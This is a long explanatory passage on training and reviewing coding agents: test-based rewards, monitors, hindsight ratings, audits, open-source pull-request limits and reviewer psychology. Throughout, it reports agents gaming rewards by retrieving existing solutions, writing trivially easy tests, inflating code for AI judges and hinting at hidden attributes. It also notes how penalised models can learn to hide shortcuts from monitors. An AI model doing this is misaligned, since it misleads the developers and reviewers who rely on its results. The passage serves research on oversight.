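A polished description can't help a program pass a test, so withheld tests are the most direct replacement for approval. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the difficulties of training coding models on tests. To build a task, the team takes a merged pull request that fixed a known problem, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its earlier state. It uses the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Some tests still check for things that aren't in the instructions. Removing tasks with such tests or unclear instructions improved the trained model on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

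The agent also found ways to pass without solving the problem. In 4.3% of attempts it retrieved existing solution material, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, network accesses and edited files and reduces the reward when it finds a known shortcut. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

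The ordinary pass rate, which counts both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A company that looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts. However, the monitor used in training was also used to label passes as clean, so a pass that relied on a shortcut it doesn't detect would be counted as clean.

Penalizing what a monitor finds can teach a model to hide it, as happened in Google's accident with written reasoning. The risk seems smaller when the monitor reads actions, because a model can't look up a solution without opening a file or making a network request, though it could still disguise the request. The Qwen team uses an AI reviewer to search recent attempts for new shortcuts, and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

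### Why no single reward is enough

*The Verification Horizon* sets three requirements for a reward. A company must be able to produce it cheaply at scale, it must reflect what the user wants, and it must stay accurate as the model gets better at exploiting it. Most existing rewards meet only two. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are cheap and can consider much more, but a stronger model can exploit them. The paper treats expert reviewers as accurate and hard to fool but too scarce. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this overrates reviewers, though their evaluators were students.

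Passing a test also doesn't show how good a fix is. A repair that removes the cause of a bug and a workaround that hides its symptom can both pass, so a pass-or-fail reward doesn't train a model to favor the repair.

Models also learned to write ever longer code when AI judges scored web pages from code and screenshots. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this. The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. Its experiments support only the narrower claim that particular rewards failed and particular repairs helped. The main test of the monitor compares training with and without it, which doesn't show how much the regular updates contributed.

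The paper also offers some support for learning from people's reactions. The team used an AI judge to label 535,737 exchanges between engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team then trained a model toward responses that got positive reactions and away from those that got negative ones. This model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the responses equally.

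Discarding the rejected responses lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. The team attributes the drop to the loss of useful material in those responses, so a company that trains on merges should be wary of discarding every rejected pull request. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, though, the model learned only from recorded work, not by trial and error.

### Later outcomes and false claims

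Fixes and reverts after a merge reflect how the code worked in use, but they miss faults that nobody notices and give an agent few failures to learn from. Rewarding an agent for every line that survives would favor code that nobody uses. Subtracting reward for confirmed faults is safer, but the company has to decide what to do when the agent repairs its own mistake. If the penalty is the same as for a fault that someone else finds, the agent does better to leave the mistake alone. With no penalty, an agent can work carelessly, repair the code quickly and still get the full reward. A reduced penalty for mistakes the agent repairs itself is a reasonable compromise.

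Penalties for false claims have a similar difficulty, because an agent can avoid them by claiming less. A company can prevent this by requiring an answer to fixed questions, such as which tests the agent ran and which required files it didn't open. It can also make the agent state the probability s that its change will pass the withheld tests, and deduct

(s − y)²

where y is 1 if the change passes and 0 if it fails. On average, the deduction is smallest when s equals the agent's real chance of passing, so neither boasting nor excessive modesty pays. The rule rewards honesty only about what the tests measure.

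### Ratings after the consequences

A reviewer who approves a change is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the agent's description can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen the outcome. During training, a second model simulates the outcome to avoid waiting for a real one. As long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the trained model can't improve the simulated outcome through persuasive wording.

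They tested the idea with a shopping chatbot. Customers needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. They trained one version on ratings from simulated customers right after the conversation, and the other on ratings from simulated customers who had learned how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then used one version or the other.

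| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. People's first ratings were almost the same for both versions, so a company that compared the versions on immediate satisfaction would have missed the difference.

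Reviewers could rate a code change after seeing it run on a realistic workload with the code that depends on it. If a language model simulates any part of that run, it should not read the agent's description of the change. Rejected changes need to be run the same way as approved ones, because reviewers can't rate the consequences of a change that never runs.

Shopping is an easier case than programming because one hidden fact determined whether a product was suitable. The java-util search that missed keys inserted in descending order would appear correct in any simulation that inserted them in another order. The study also tested small chatbot models in brief conversations rather than on long pieces of work.

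### Approval one step at a time

A different risk arises when an agent can influence how someone will later measure the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final score also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA, each step earns only

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

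The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count in training. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways the overseer recognizes as useful.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI evaluator scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, including sets in which every test had the same expected output. It then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on withheld tests.

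Averaged over ten training runs, the MONA version got a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests. Both versions used the same evaluator and scoring, but under MONA, writing easy tests earned no credit from the code that later passed them.

The experiment had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this subtly affected the learning. MONA would not prevent the model from writing code that hard-codes the expected answer to each test, because doing so takes only one step.

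Approval is thus a remedy when an overseer understands each step and judges it before seeing the result, and the agent gains nothing from that step later. An ordinary merge decision comes at the end and covers the tests, code and description together. An agent can still win approval with a misleading description, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to influence the approval of the current step. To get the benefit of stepwise approval, a company would have to rate the tests before the agent wrote the code.

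MONA and RLHS give conflicting advice about basing rewards on outcomes. In another MONA experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality. When its approval depended on the decision a frozen model made from the summary, the summarizing model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against hindsight ratings for future, more capable systems, and would handle persuasion within a single step by other means.

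For a coding agent, the better choice depends on whether the agent can affect the measurement. If it can't access the withheld tests and benchmarks, knowing the outcome should make ratings more accurate. If it writes the tests that will judge its code, someone should approve those tests on their merits. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Agents have become much more capable since then, but patching a reward still works when developers notice how an agent is exploiting it, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls.

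### Audits

Checking every approved change may cost too much, so a company could keep approval as the main reward and audit a sample. Suppose an approved change earns 1, but earns −F if an audit finds it wrong. Let p be the share of approved changes that the company audits and d the chance that an audit finds the fault. An incorrect change that reviewers approve then earns on average

(1 − p·d) − p·d·F = 1 − p·d·(1 + F)

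An incorrect change no longer has a positive expected reward once p·d·(1 + F) reaches 1, where p is the share of changes audited, d is the share of faults an audit finds, and F is the penalty on top of losing the reward, as a multiple of that reward. If the company audits one change in ten and finds 80% of the faults, F has to be 11.5. With a penalty equal to the reward, an incorrect change would still earn an expected 0.84 of the reward.

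| Share of approved changes audited | F needed if audits find half the faults | F needed if audits find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 24 |
| 10% | 19 | 11.5 |
| 25% | 7 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.25 |

The formula treats all faults alike. If audits never find a certain type of fault, it keeps earning the full reward however large F is, and training will favor it over the types that audits catch. The same is true of changes that the auditors can't test, such as fixes that need a live database. A company should calculate p and d separately for these changes, or leave them out of training.

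Rare, heavy penalties are also hard to learn from. With a 10% audit rate and F at 11.5, an incorrect change usually earns 1 and occasionally loses 11.5, for an average of zero. Auditing every change with F at 0.25 gives the same average, but the variance of the reward is 46 times smaller. At the lower audit rate, an agent would need 46 times as many verdicts to estimate the average as precisely, or 4.6 times as many audits. A company with a fixed audit budget may therefore do better to audit every change in a smaller set and train only on that set, as long as the set is varied enough.

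Mistaken audits do more harm as the penalty F grows. If audits wrongly reject a share e of correct changes, an approved correct change earns 1 − p·e·(1 + F) on average. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human patches that their projects had already merged. At that error rate, with p at 0.10 and F at 11.5, a correct change would earn only 0.6. The heavy penalty should therefore apply to faults that someone can reproduce, and a second reviewer's doubts should count for much less.

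### Avoiding hard tasks

At the break-even penalty, an incorrect change earns nothing on average, so an agent loses nothing by attempting a hard task. A larger penalty changes this. Suppose an incorrect change loses L on average, declining a task earns zero, and reviewers approve whatever the agent submits. Submitting then pays only if the chance of being correct exceeds

L ÷ (1 + L)

When p is 0.10 and d is 0.8, raising F from 11.5 to 24 makes L equal to 1, so the agent does best to decline anything it is less than 50% likely to get right. Raising F to 49 increases that threshold to 75%.

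Some caution in an agent is useful, since many maintainers would rather be told that it could not fix a bug than merge a wrong fix. A company can choose L according to how much more harm a wrong merge does than an unfinished task.

An agent can raise its merge rate by dropping hard tasks, so the company should assign the tasks itself and measure correct changes per task assigned. It could also give the agent a small reward for accurately reporting why it stopped, but that reward has to be smaller than what an honest attempt would earn. At the break-even penalty, if reviewers approve every submission, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 on average, so a reward of 0.4 for giving up would teach the agent not to try.

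### DataFusion's limits on pull requests

Open-source projects can't impose penalties like these on outsiders. Losing the value of 11.5 merges does little to deter someone who can open a new account, so projects have turned to rules about who may submit what. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents one such rule, a GitHub feature that limits pull requests, as a way to manage their volume.

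Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb used to regard the effort of writing a pull request as a sign of commitment, but a short prompt can now produce one that takes much longer to review than the prompt took to write.

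DataFusion now allows contributors without write access three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. If each stays open for two weeks, a contributor can submit at most 78 a year, so every weak pull request takes a place that a better one could have had. This gives people a reason to be selective about which of their agents' changes they submit. But someone who wants merges will choose the changes most likely to win approval, which may not be the ones most likely to be correct. A person with several accounts can also get around the limit.

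The maintainers also decline pull requests from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. They close others sooner when the author ignores review comments or replies with unedited AI output. A script helps them identify unusually prolific authors. Quick closures partly undo the limit, because each one makes room for another submission. A waiting period after a closure would prevent this.

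The clearest measured result is a drop in testing time at Apache DataFusion. In the fall, automated tests sometimes took more than seven hours to start on the servers it shares with other Apache projects. The maintainers moved most testing of outside pull requests to the contributors' own copies of the project, and the time needed for tests on the main project fell to minutes. According to the contributor guide, the full tests still run on the combined code before a merge, so a contributor can't avoid them by altering the copy.

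Lamb also began examining approved pull requests before they were merged and requesting changes much more often. One pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after its author had to explain its comments in their own words. Another went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. The maintainers stopped a series of patches that each added a special case for certain queries and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. They are now working on a general design, which they might not have done if they had judged each patch separately.

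Lamb chose these examples because they went well, and the line counts measure ease of review rather than correctness. The number of open pull requests is still climbing. DataFusion changed several rules within a few months and has no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the number would have climbed faster without the limit. Auditing a sample of merges from before and after the rule changes would show whether the merged code had become more correct.

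### Evidence and independent approval

Projects can also ask for evidence that a change works. Autoware's *AI contribution policy* requires contributors to say what they checked and how. An agent can write such a statement without checking anything, so the statement is most useful when someone can repeat the check. Apache DataFusion generally expects benchmark results with a performance change and, where no suitable benchmark exists, suggests adding one in a separate pull request first. Reviewers can then run the same benchmark on the old and new code. Doing so would have exposed the Blender pull request whose before and after timings came from the same version.

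Signs of effort are much weaker evidence. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, advises DataFusion contributors to leave failed attempts in the commit history, write the description themselves and comment on their own code. These habits help reviewers, and for now they may separate careful people from careless ones. But an agent trained on approvals could learn to leave a few failed attempts in the history and add thoughtful comments. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI* forbids AI-written descriptions except for translation and grammar edits. This removes one way to persuade reviewers if contributors comply, but maintainers can't reliably check whether they do.

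Requiring a second person's approval would create a lot of work because most agent merges are self-merges, and a project with only one maintainer would have nobody to ask. A project could apply the rule only to changes that affect how the program behaves.

The second person also has to form an independent opinion. At DataFusion, where a committer merges a pull request after approval, Lamb increasingly sees maintainers approve changes seemingly because a coding agent did. For major changes, the project usually waits at least 24 hours between approval and merge so that others can object.

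### Refusing outside pull requests

Some projects no longer accept code from outsiders. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes outside pull requests and turns them into bug reports or discussions. The maintainers then use their own agents to write the code. Vercel says its agents write 25–35% of merged pull requests and close 70–80% of issues for its AI SDK toolkit.

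This gives a project many of the powers of a company that trains agents. It can read the agents' logs, give them tasks with hidden tests and audit one configuration often enough to learn how reliable it is. But Vercel's figures measure output, not correctness. One of its engineers said in a video that the team comes to trust a configuration that has succeeded before. If success means that the team merged the result, the project is selecting its own agents for their ability to get changes approved.

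The web framework Astro uses agents to reproduce reported bugs and suggest fixes. It usefully adds a step in which the user who reported the bug tries the fix before a maintainer looks at it. That user sees a real consequence, much as the shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The user's report shows whether the original problem has gone away, but it may not reveal whether the fix has broken other features.

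### The cost to newcomers

Rules that favor established contributors help reviewers use their time well, but they can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. As Lamb explained in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), DataFusion received so many new submissions that regular contributors waited weeks for a review. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb admits that newcomers need reviews to build the record that would give them priority, but expects motivated ones to find a way.

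That expectation may be too optimistic for people with little free time, and projects need some of them to stay. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that reviewers of the Godot game engine find the work rewarding partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. They lose that reward when their feedback only goes into a machine. The foundation wants to reduce the burden on reviewers while keeping a way for new contributors to become maintainers.

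Some contribution rules burden honest beginners much more than others. A limit of three open pull requests rarely affects a first-time contributor. Providing repeatable evidence takes time, but a beginner can do it through good work. Requiring accounts to be a year old excludes new users however good their work is, while a patient operator can create accounts in advance and fill their histories with trivial changes. Account age should therefore be a last resort, and it can't show that an account is safe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that people already trusted.

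A project could also set aside a fixed share of its review time for first-time contributors and choose among their pull requests at random. Some would still wait a long time, but each would have a chance of review that didn't depend on reputation or polish. If the project also audited those changes, it would learn how often newcomers' work is correct and whether its other rules exclude more good changes than bad ones.

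## Training reviewers and organizing the review

Contribution rules control which pull requests reach reviewers, but reviewers still have to find the faults in them. Researchers have tested ways to help, including checklists, reordering files and hiding the author's name. None of these experiments used pull requests from coding agents, so the results may not fully apply to them. Most measured only how many planted faults people found. This helps predict the false approval rate (a0) but not the hit rate (a1), which falls if reviewers become suspicious of everything and reject more correct changes.

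### Prompts and checklists

The largest improvement came from a single instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change that registered users for a web service. The change had two security flaws. It could write a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. One of the four groups got no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those also got a checklist.

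| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. The instruction alone raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each flaw. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, not even the short one that the researchers had tailored to the change.

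Reviewers without the instruction who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed the weak algorithm most often said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. An instruction can redirect reviewers' attention but can't supply missing knowledge, such as the fact that MD5 is unsafe.

The instruction also happened to name the right type of fault. Everyone reviewed flawed code, so the experiment doesn't show how many sound changes the same instruction would lead people to reject, or which other faults they would overlook while thinking about security. A project could limit these risks by choosing one question to suit each change. For a change to the login code, the question might be what happens to user data when something fails, and for a performance fix, it might be which inputs now give a different result.

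Checklists for ordinary faults have weaker support. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) analyzed reviews by 67 developers, who each did three. On average, developers found 7.0% of the faults without help, 9.7% with a checklist and 7.3% with a guided checklist, in which software led them through the relevant items step by step. The guided group also took the longest, averaging 82 minutes, compared with 51 for the group without help.

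Most of these developers had little experience of code review, and they found so few faults that any real benefit would have been hard to detect. There was weak evidence that the guided checklist helped with the small change and that the plain checklist helped with one of the two large changes. The survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simpler ones. The evidence so far favors asking reviewers one specific question over giving them a long checklist.

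### File order

GitHub shows the files in a pull request in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analyzed 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test.

They then asked 106 people to review a change to five files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. For some participants, these two files were swapped. One fault denied a 10% discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation promised it to levels 2 to 4. Of the people who saw this file first, 61% found the fault (34 of 56), compared with 36% of those who saw it last (18 of 50). The other fault made the program apply two shipping rates to British orders. People found it 52% of the time when it was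 in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last file for 6.1 minutes. Yet about three quarters of them thought the position of the faults had made no difference to them.

The researchers changed the order of the files by renaming them, and an agent can choose names for the files it creates. There is no evidence that agents exploit this, but training on approval could reinforce any naming habit that happens to put weak code last. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first, or that the code's author could tell reviewers where to start. The second is risky when the author is an agent that benefits from approval, because it gives the agent more control over where reviewers look. A reviewer can instead start with the file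 where a mistake would do the most damage.

Reviewers may also benefit from reading the tests first when the agent wrote them. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who saw the tests first found more faults in the tests and the same proportion of faults in the main code.

### Hiding the author's name

The experiment with job titles at Microsoft showed that an author's identity can change how reviewers rate identical code. One remedy is to hide the author's identity. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tried this at Google with a browser extension that removed authors' names. Three hundred engineers reported on 5,217 reviews with the name hidden, while a randomly chosen comparison group reviewed as usual.

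In ordinary reviews, the engineers correctly guessed the author 77% of the time, usually from the part of the code or the kind of change. They guessed correctly in only 5% of "readability" reviews, which check whether code follows Google's recommended practices and go to randomly assigned reviewers. Hiding the author's name did not clearly change how long reviews took or how often Google later rolled back the approved changes. The study did not test whether hiding the name reduced bias.

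In a third of the 198 comments on the benefits of hiding the author's name, engineers mentioned more thorough reviews, because reviewers could no longer rely on the author's expertise or standing. In slightly more, they mentioned no benefit or weren't sure. In the 233 comments on drawbacks, 48% mentioned missing context, such as why the author had made the change or how urgent it was, and 21% mentioned difficulty talking to the author. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend a button that reveals the name when necessary, which the engineers used in fewer than 1% of reviews. The researchers also recommend showing the author's time zone and revealing the name after approval.

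Hiding the name also removes a track record that may be informative. Suppose the two authors from the earlier example, whose changes are correct nine times in ten and six times in ten, submit equally often.

| Check that the change has passed | First author, name known | Second author, name known | Either author, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read (correct changes pass twice as often) | 95% likely correct | 75% | 86% |
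| Demanding test (correct changes pass 50 times as often) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

After only a quick read, the second author's change is nearly five times as likely to be wrong as the first author's, but a reviewer who can't see the names has no reason to check it more closely. After a demanding test, hiding the names does almost no harm. A project could hide the author during the first reading, then show how often audits had found that author's or agent's changes correct, so the reviewer could decide how much more to check. That arrangement is untested, and it can't help when people merge their own agent's work, as they do in most agent merges.

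### Why people miss rare faults

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

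Psychologists have proposed that people miss rare targets because they may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or pay less attention to things that resemble it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers had often noticed a rare target but answered too quickly, and caught their mistake when they had a chance to correct it. That chance doesn't help with harder searches, as Chen and Howe point out, and code review probably resembles those more closely.

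Applying any of this to code review is an extrapolation. A searcher can recognize a letter or a weapon by its shape, whereas a reviewer may have to understand several files to recognize a fault. Faults in agents' changes also aren't always rare, as Qi and colleagues found when they tested merged performance fixes, but a particular kind, such as a leaked password, may turn up only a few times a year.

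If code reviewers become less careful when faults are rare, they will miss a larger share of a better agent's faults. Suppose an agent goes from getting 60% of its changes right to 90%, and the share of wrong changes that its reviewers approve rises from 30% to 60%. Out of every 100 changes, the number of wrong ones they approve falls from 12 to 6. It would have fallen to 3 if the reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

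### Planting known faults

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with planted threats. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener detects the weapon, the system immediately identifies it as fake. Screeners with poor monthly results have to take more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a particular letter among similar ones. In the first experiment, the letter appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained it, with feedback after each answer, raised detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two target letters, planting targets raised detection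 from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The planted targets had to resemble the real ones to improve detection. When students looked for two different letters and the researchers planted only one, the students did not get better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting a letter drew attention to similar shapes rather than making people search more of the display. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

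Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planting targets with adding a second reader. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and spent the time saved on planted targets. With simulated tumors, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, but it did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with tumors from images without them. At an approval gate, the same effect would lead reviewers to approve fewer incorrect changes but also fewer correct ones, with little or no gain in telling them apart. Chen and Howe cite two earlier studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of people who examine cells for cancer, that did find better discrimination after bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

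A company could adapt the method to code, although it is untested there:

1. Take a change that an audit has found correct and introduce one fault of a kind the agent has produced before.
2. Put it in the ordinary review queue, and set the system to block the merge whatever the verdict.
3. Show the reviewer the fault as soon as the verdict is in.
4. Vary the faults, since reviewers may improve only at finding the kinds they have seen.

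The company should tell reviewers in advance that some changes will contain planted faults, and it should keep the verdicts on those changes out of the agent's training data. It should also track how often reviewers reject changes that audits found correct, because planted faults may make reviewers too suspicious.

Planting faults also provides a running estimate of the false approval rate. A reviewer who handles 40 pull requests a week could review two more with planted faults, or roughly 100 a year, which adds about 5% to the workload. If the reviewer approves 30 of those 100, the false approval rate is 30%, give or take nine percentage points. This estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the company planted, which may be easier or harder to find than the agent's own.

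### A reading routine

For changes where a mistake would matter, a reviewer could practice this routine:

1. Read the original task and then the diff, before the agent's description.
2. Write down what the change should do, including at least one awkward case.
3. Read the description and check one important claim by running the code.
4. Decide, and record the reason.

In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, a discount function returned zero for level 2 instead of the documented 10%. Only 52 of the 106 participants found this fault. A reviewer could have found it by writing down the expected discount from the documentation, then running the function for level 2 and comparing the result.

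The steps differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Diff before description | Indirect: experiments show that labels and file position can affect reviewers, but they did not test this order |
| Writing down what to expect | Indirect: the security instruction shows that a specific question can direct attention |
| Running one claim | Direct evidence that re-running exposes false claims, but not that one check is enough |
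| Recording a reason | None on accuracy; it makes later audits and training data easier to interpret |

Reviewers can run code and still reach the wrong verdict, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did when they ran their own tests and approved many wrong programs. A check is more useful when incorrect changes are less likely to pass it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a change is 75% likely to be correct, and correct changes pass a certain check 98% of the time. If incorrect changes pass it half the time, a pass raises the reviewer's estimate to about 85%. If incorrect changes pass it 95% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to about 76%. Incorrect changes will often pass the agent's own test, so the awkward case from step 2 is usually a better choice.

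The routine may not suit everyone. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers others had recommended as especially good and found that they used opportunistic strategies to understand and evaluate a change, so a fixed order might slow them down. It could also confuse someone who needs the description to understand an unfamiliar part of the project, though the original task should supply some of that context.

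A company can test the routine by randomly assigning planted faults to reviewers who follow it and reviewers who work as usual. Detecting a fall in false approvals from 30% to 20% would take about 290 planted faults in each group. The company should also compare how often each group approves correct changes and how long the reviews take. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data, a typical review took around four minutes of active work, so a routine that added ten minutes would take far too long to apply to every change.

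### Which changes need a person

Some organizations now let software approve changes that seem safe. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes RADAR, a system at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. The machine-learning library PyTorch has an open-source version called GreenLight, in which an AI reviewer can approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Sonar describe similar systems that leave risky changes to people.

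The case for a human review depends on how much harm it is likely to prevent. Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting good changes, a review is worth doing when

w·c·H > C

where w is the chance that a change is still wrong after the automatic checks, c the chance that a reviewer would catch the fault, H the cost of the fault if it gets through, and C the cost of the review. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of all faults. If a fault costs ten hours to put right, the review is worthwhile when the change has more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. For code where a fault would cost a hundred hours, the threshold falls to 0.7%. A one-line change to a permission check may therefore need a person more than a thousand lines of documentation do.

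Automatic approval saves time, but it can let more wrong changes through unless reviewers use that time to check the remaining changes more carefully. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong and reviewers approve 30% of the wrong ones, so 15 get through. An automatic system then approves the 600 safest changes, six of which are wrong. Reviewers see the other 400, including 44 wrong ones. If they still approve 30% of those, about 13 get through, for a total of about 19. To get back to 15, they would have to approve only about 20% of the wrong changes they see.

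They might manage this, because they have more time for each change and because faults now make up 11% of what they see instead of 5%. If the findings on rarity apply to code, the higher share of faults alone should make them somewhat more alert.

Agents can also exploit a risk score. If changes with low scores are easier to merge, training on merges will reward changes that look low-risk, whether or not they are. The company should leave automatic approvals out of the agent's reward and include automatically approved changes in its random audits. The same safeguards should apply to any rule that treats maintainers' own pull requests as trusted, because agents such as Codex submit their work through a developer's account.

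### AI assistance for reviewers

People can also review changes with help from AI. In an early experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code, partly using bugs that people had deliberately inserted. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, while catching about as many bugs.

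*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit in a later experiment, in which 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. With the AI review, they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. They also tended to concentrate on the places the AI had pointed out.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what today's assistants can find, but false alarms may remain a problem. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues asked models to look for vulnerabilities in code files. Given a neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, flagged 96% of files with a known vulnerability but also 88% of files where developers had fixed it. Some of the fixed files may have contained other real faults.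 Framing can also sway automated reviewers.

An AI review can also replace a person's own judgment, as Lamb suspected at DataFusion. A reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down a provisional verdict before reading the AI's comments, though this order is untested too. Asking the assistant for a test that fails on the new code, instead of an overall opinion, also helps. The reviewer can run the test and confirm that the task requires the behavior it checks, without trusting the assistant's judgment.
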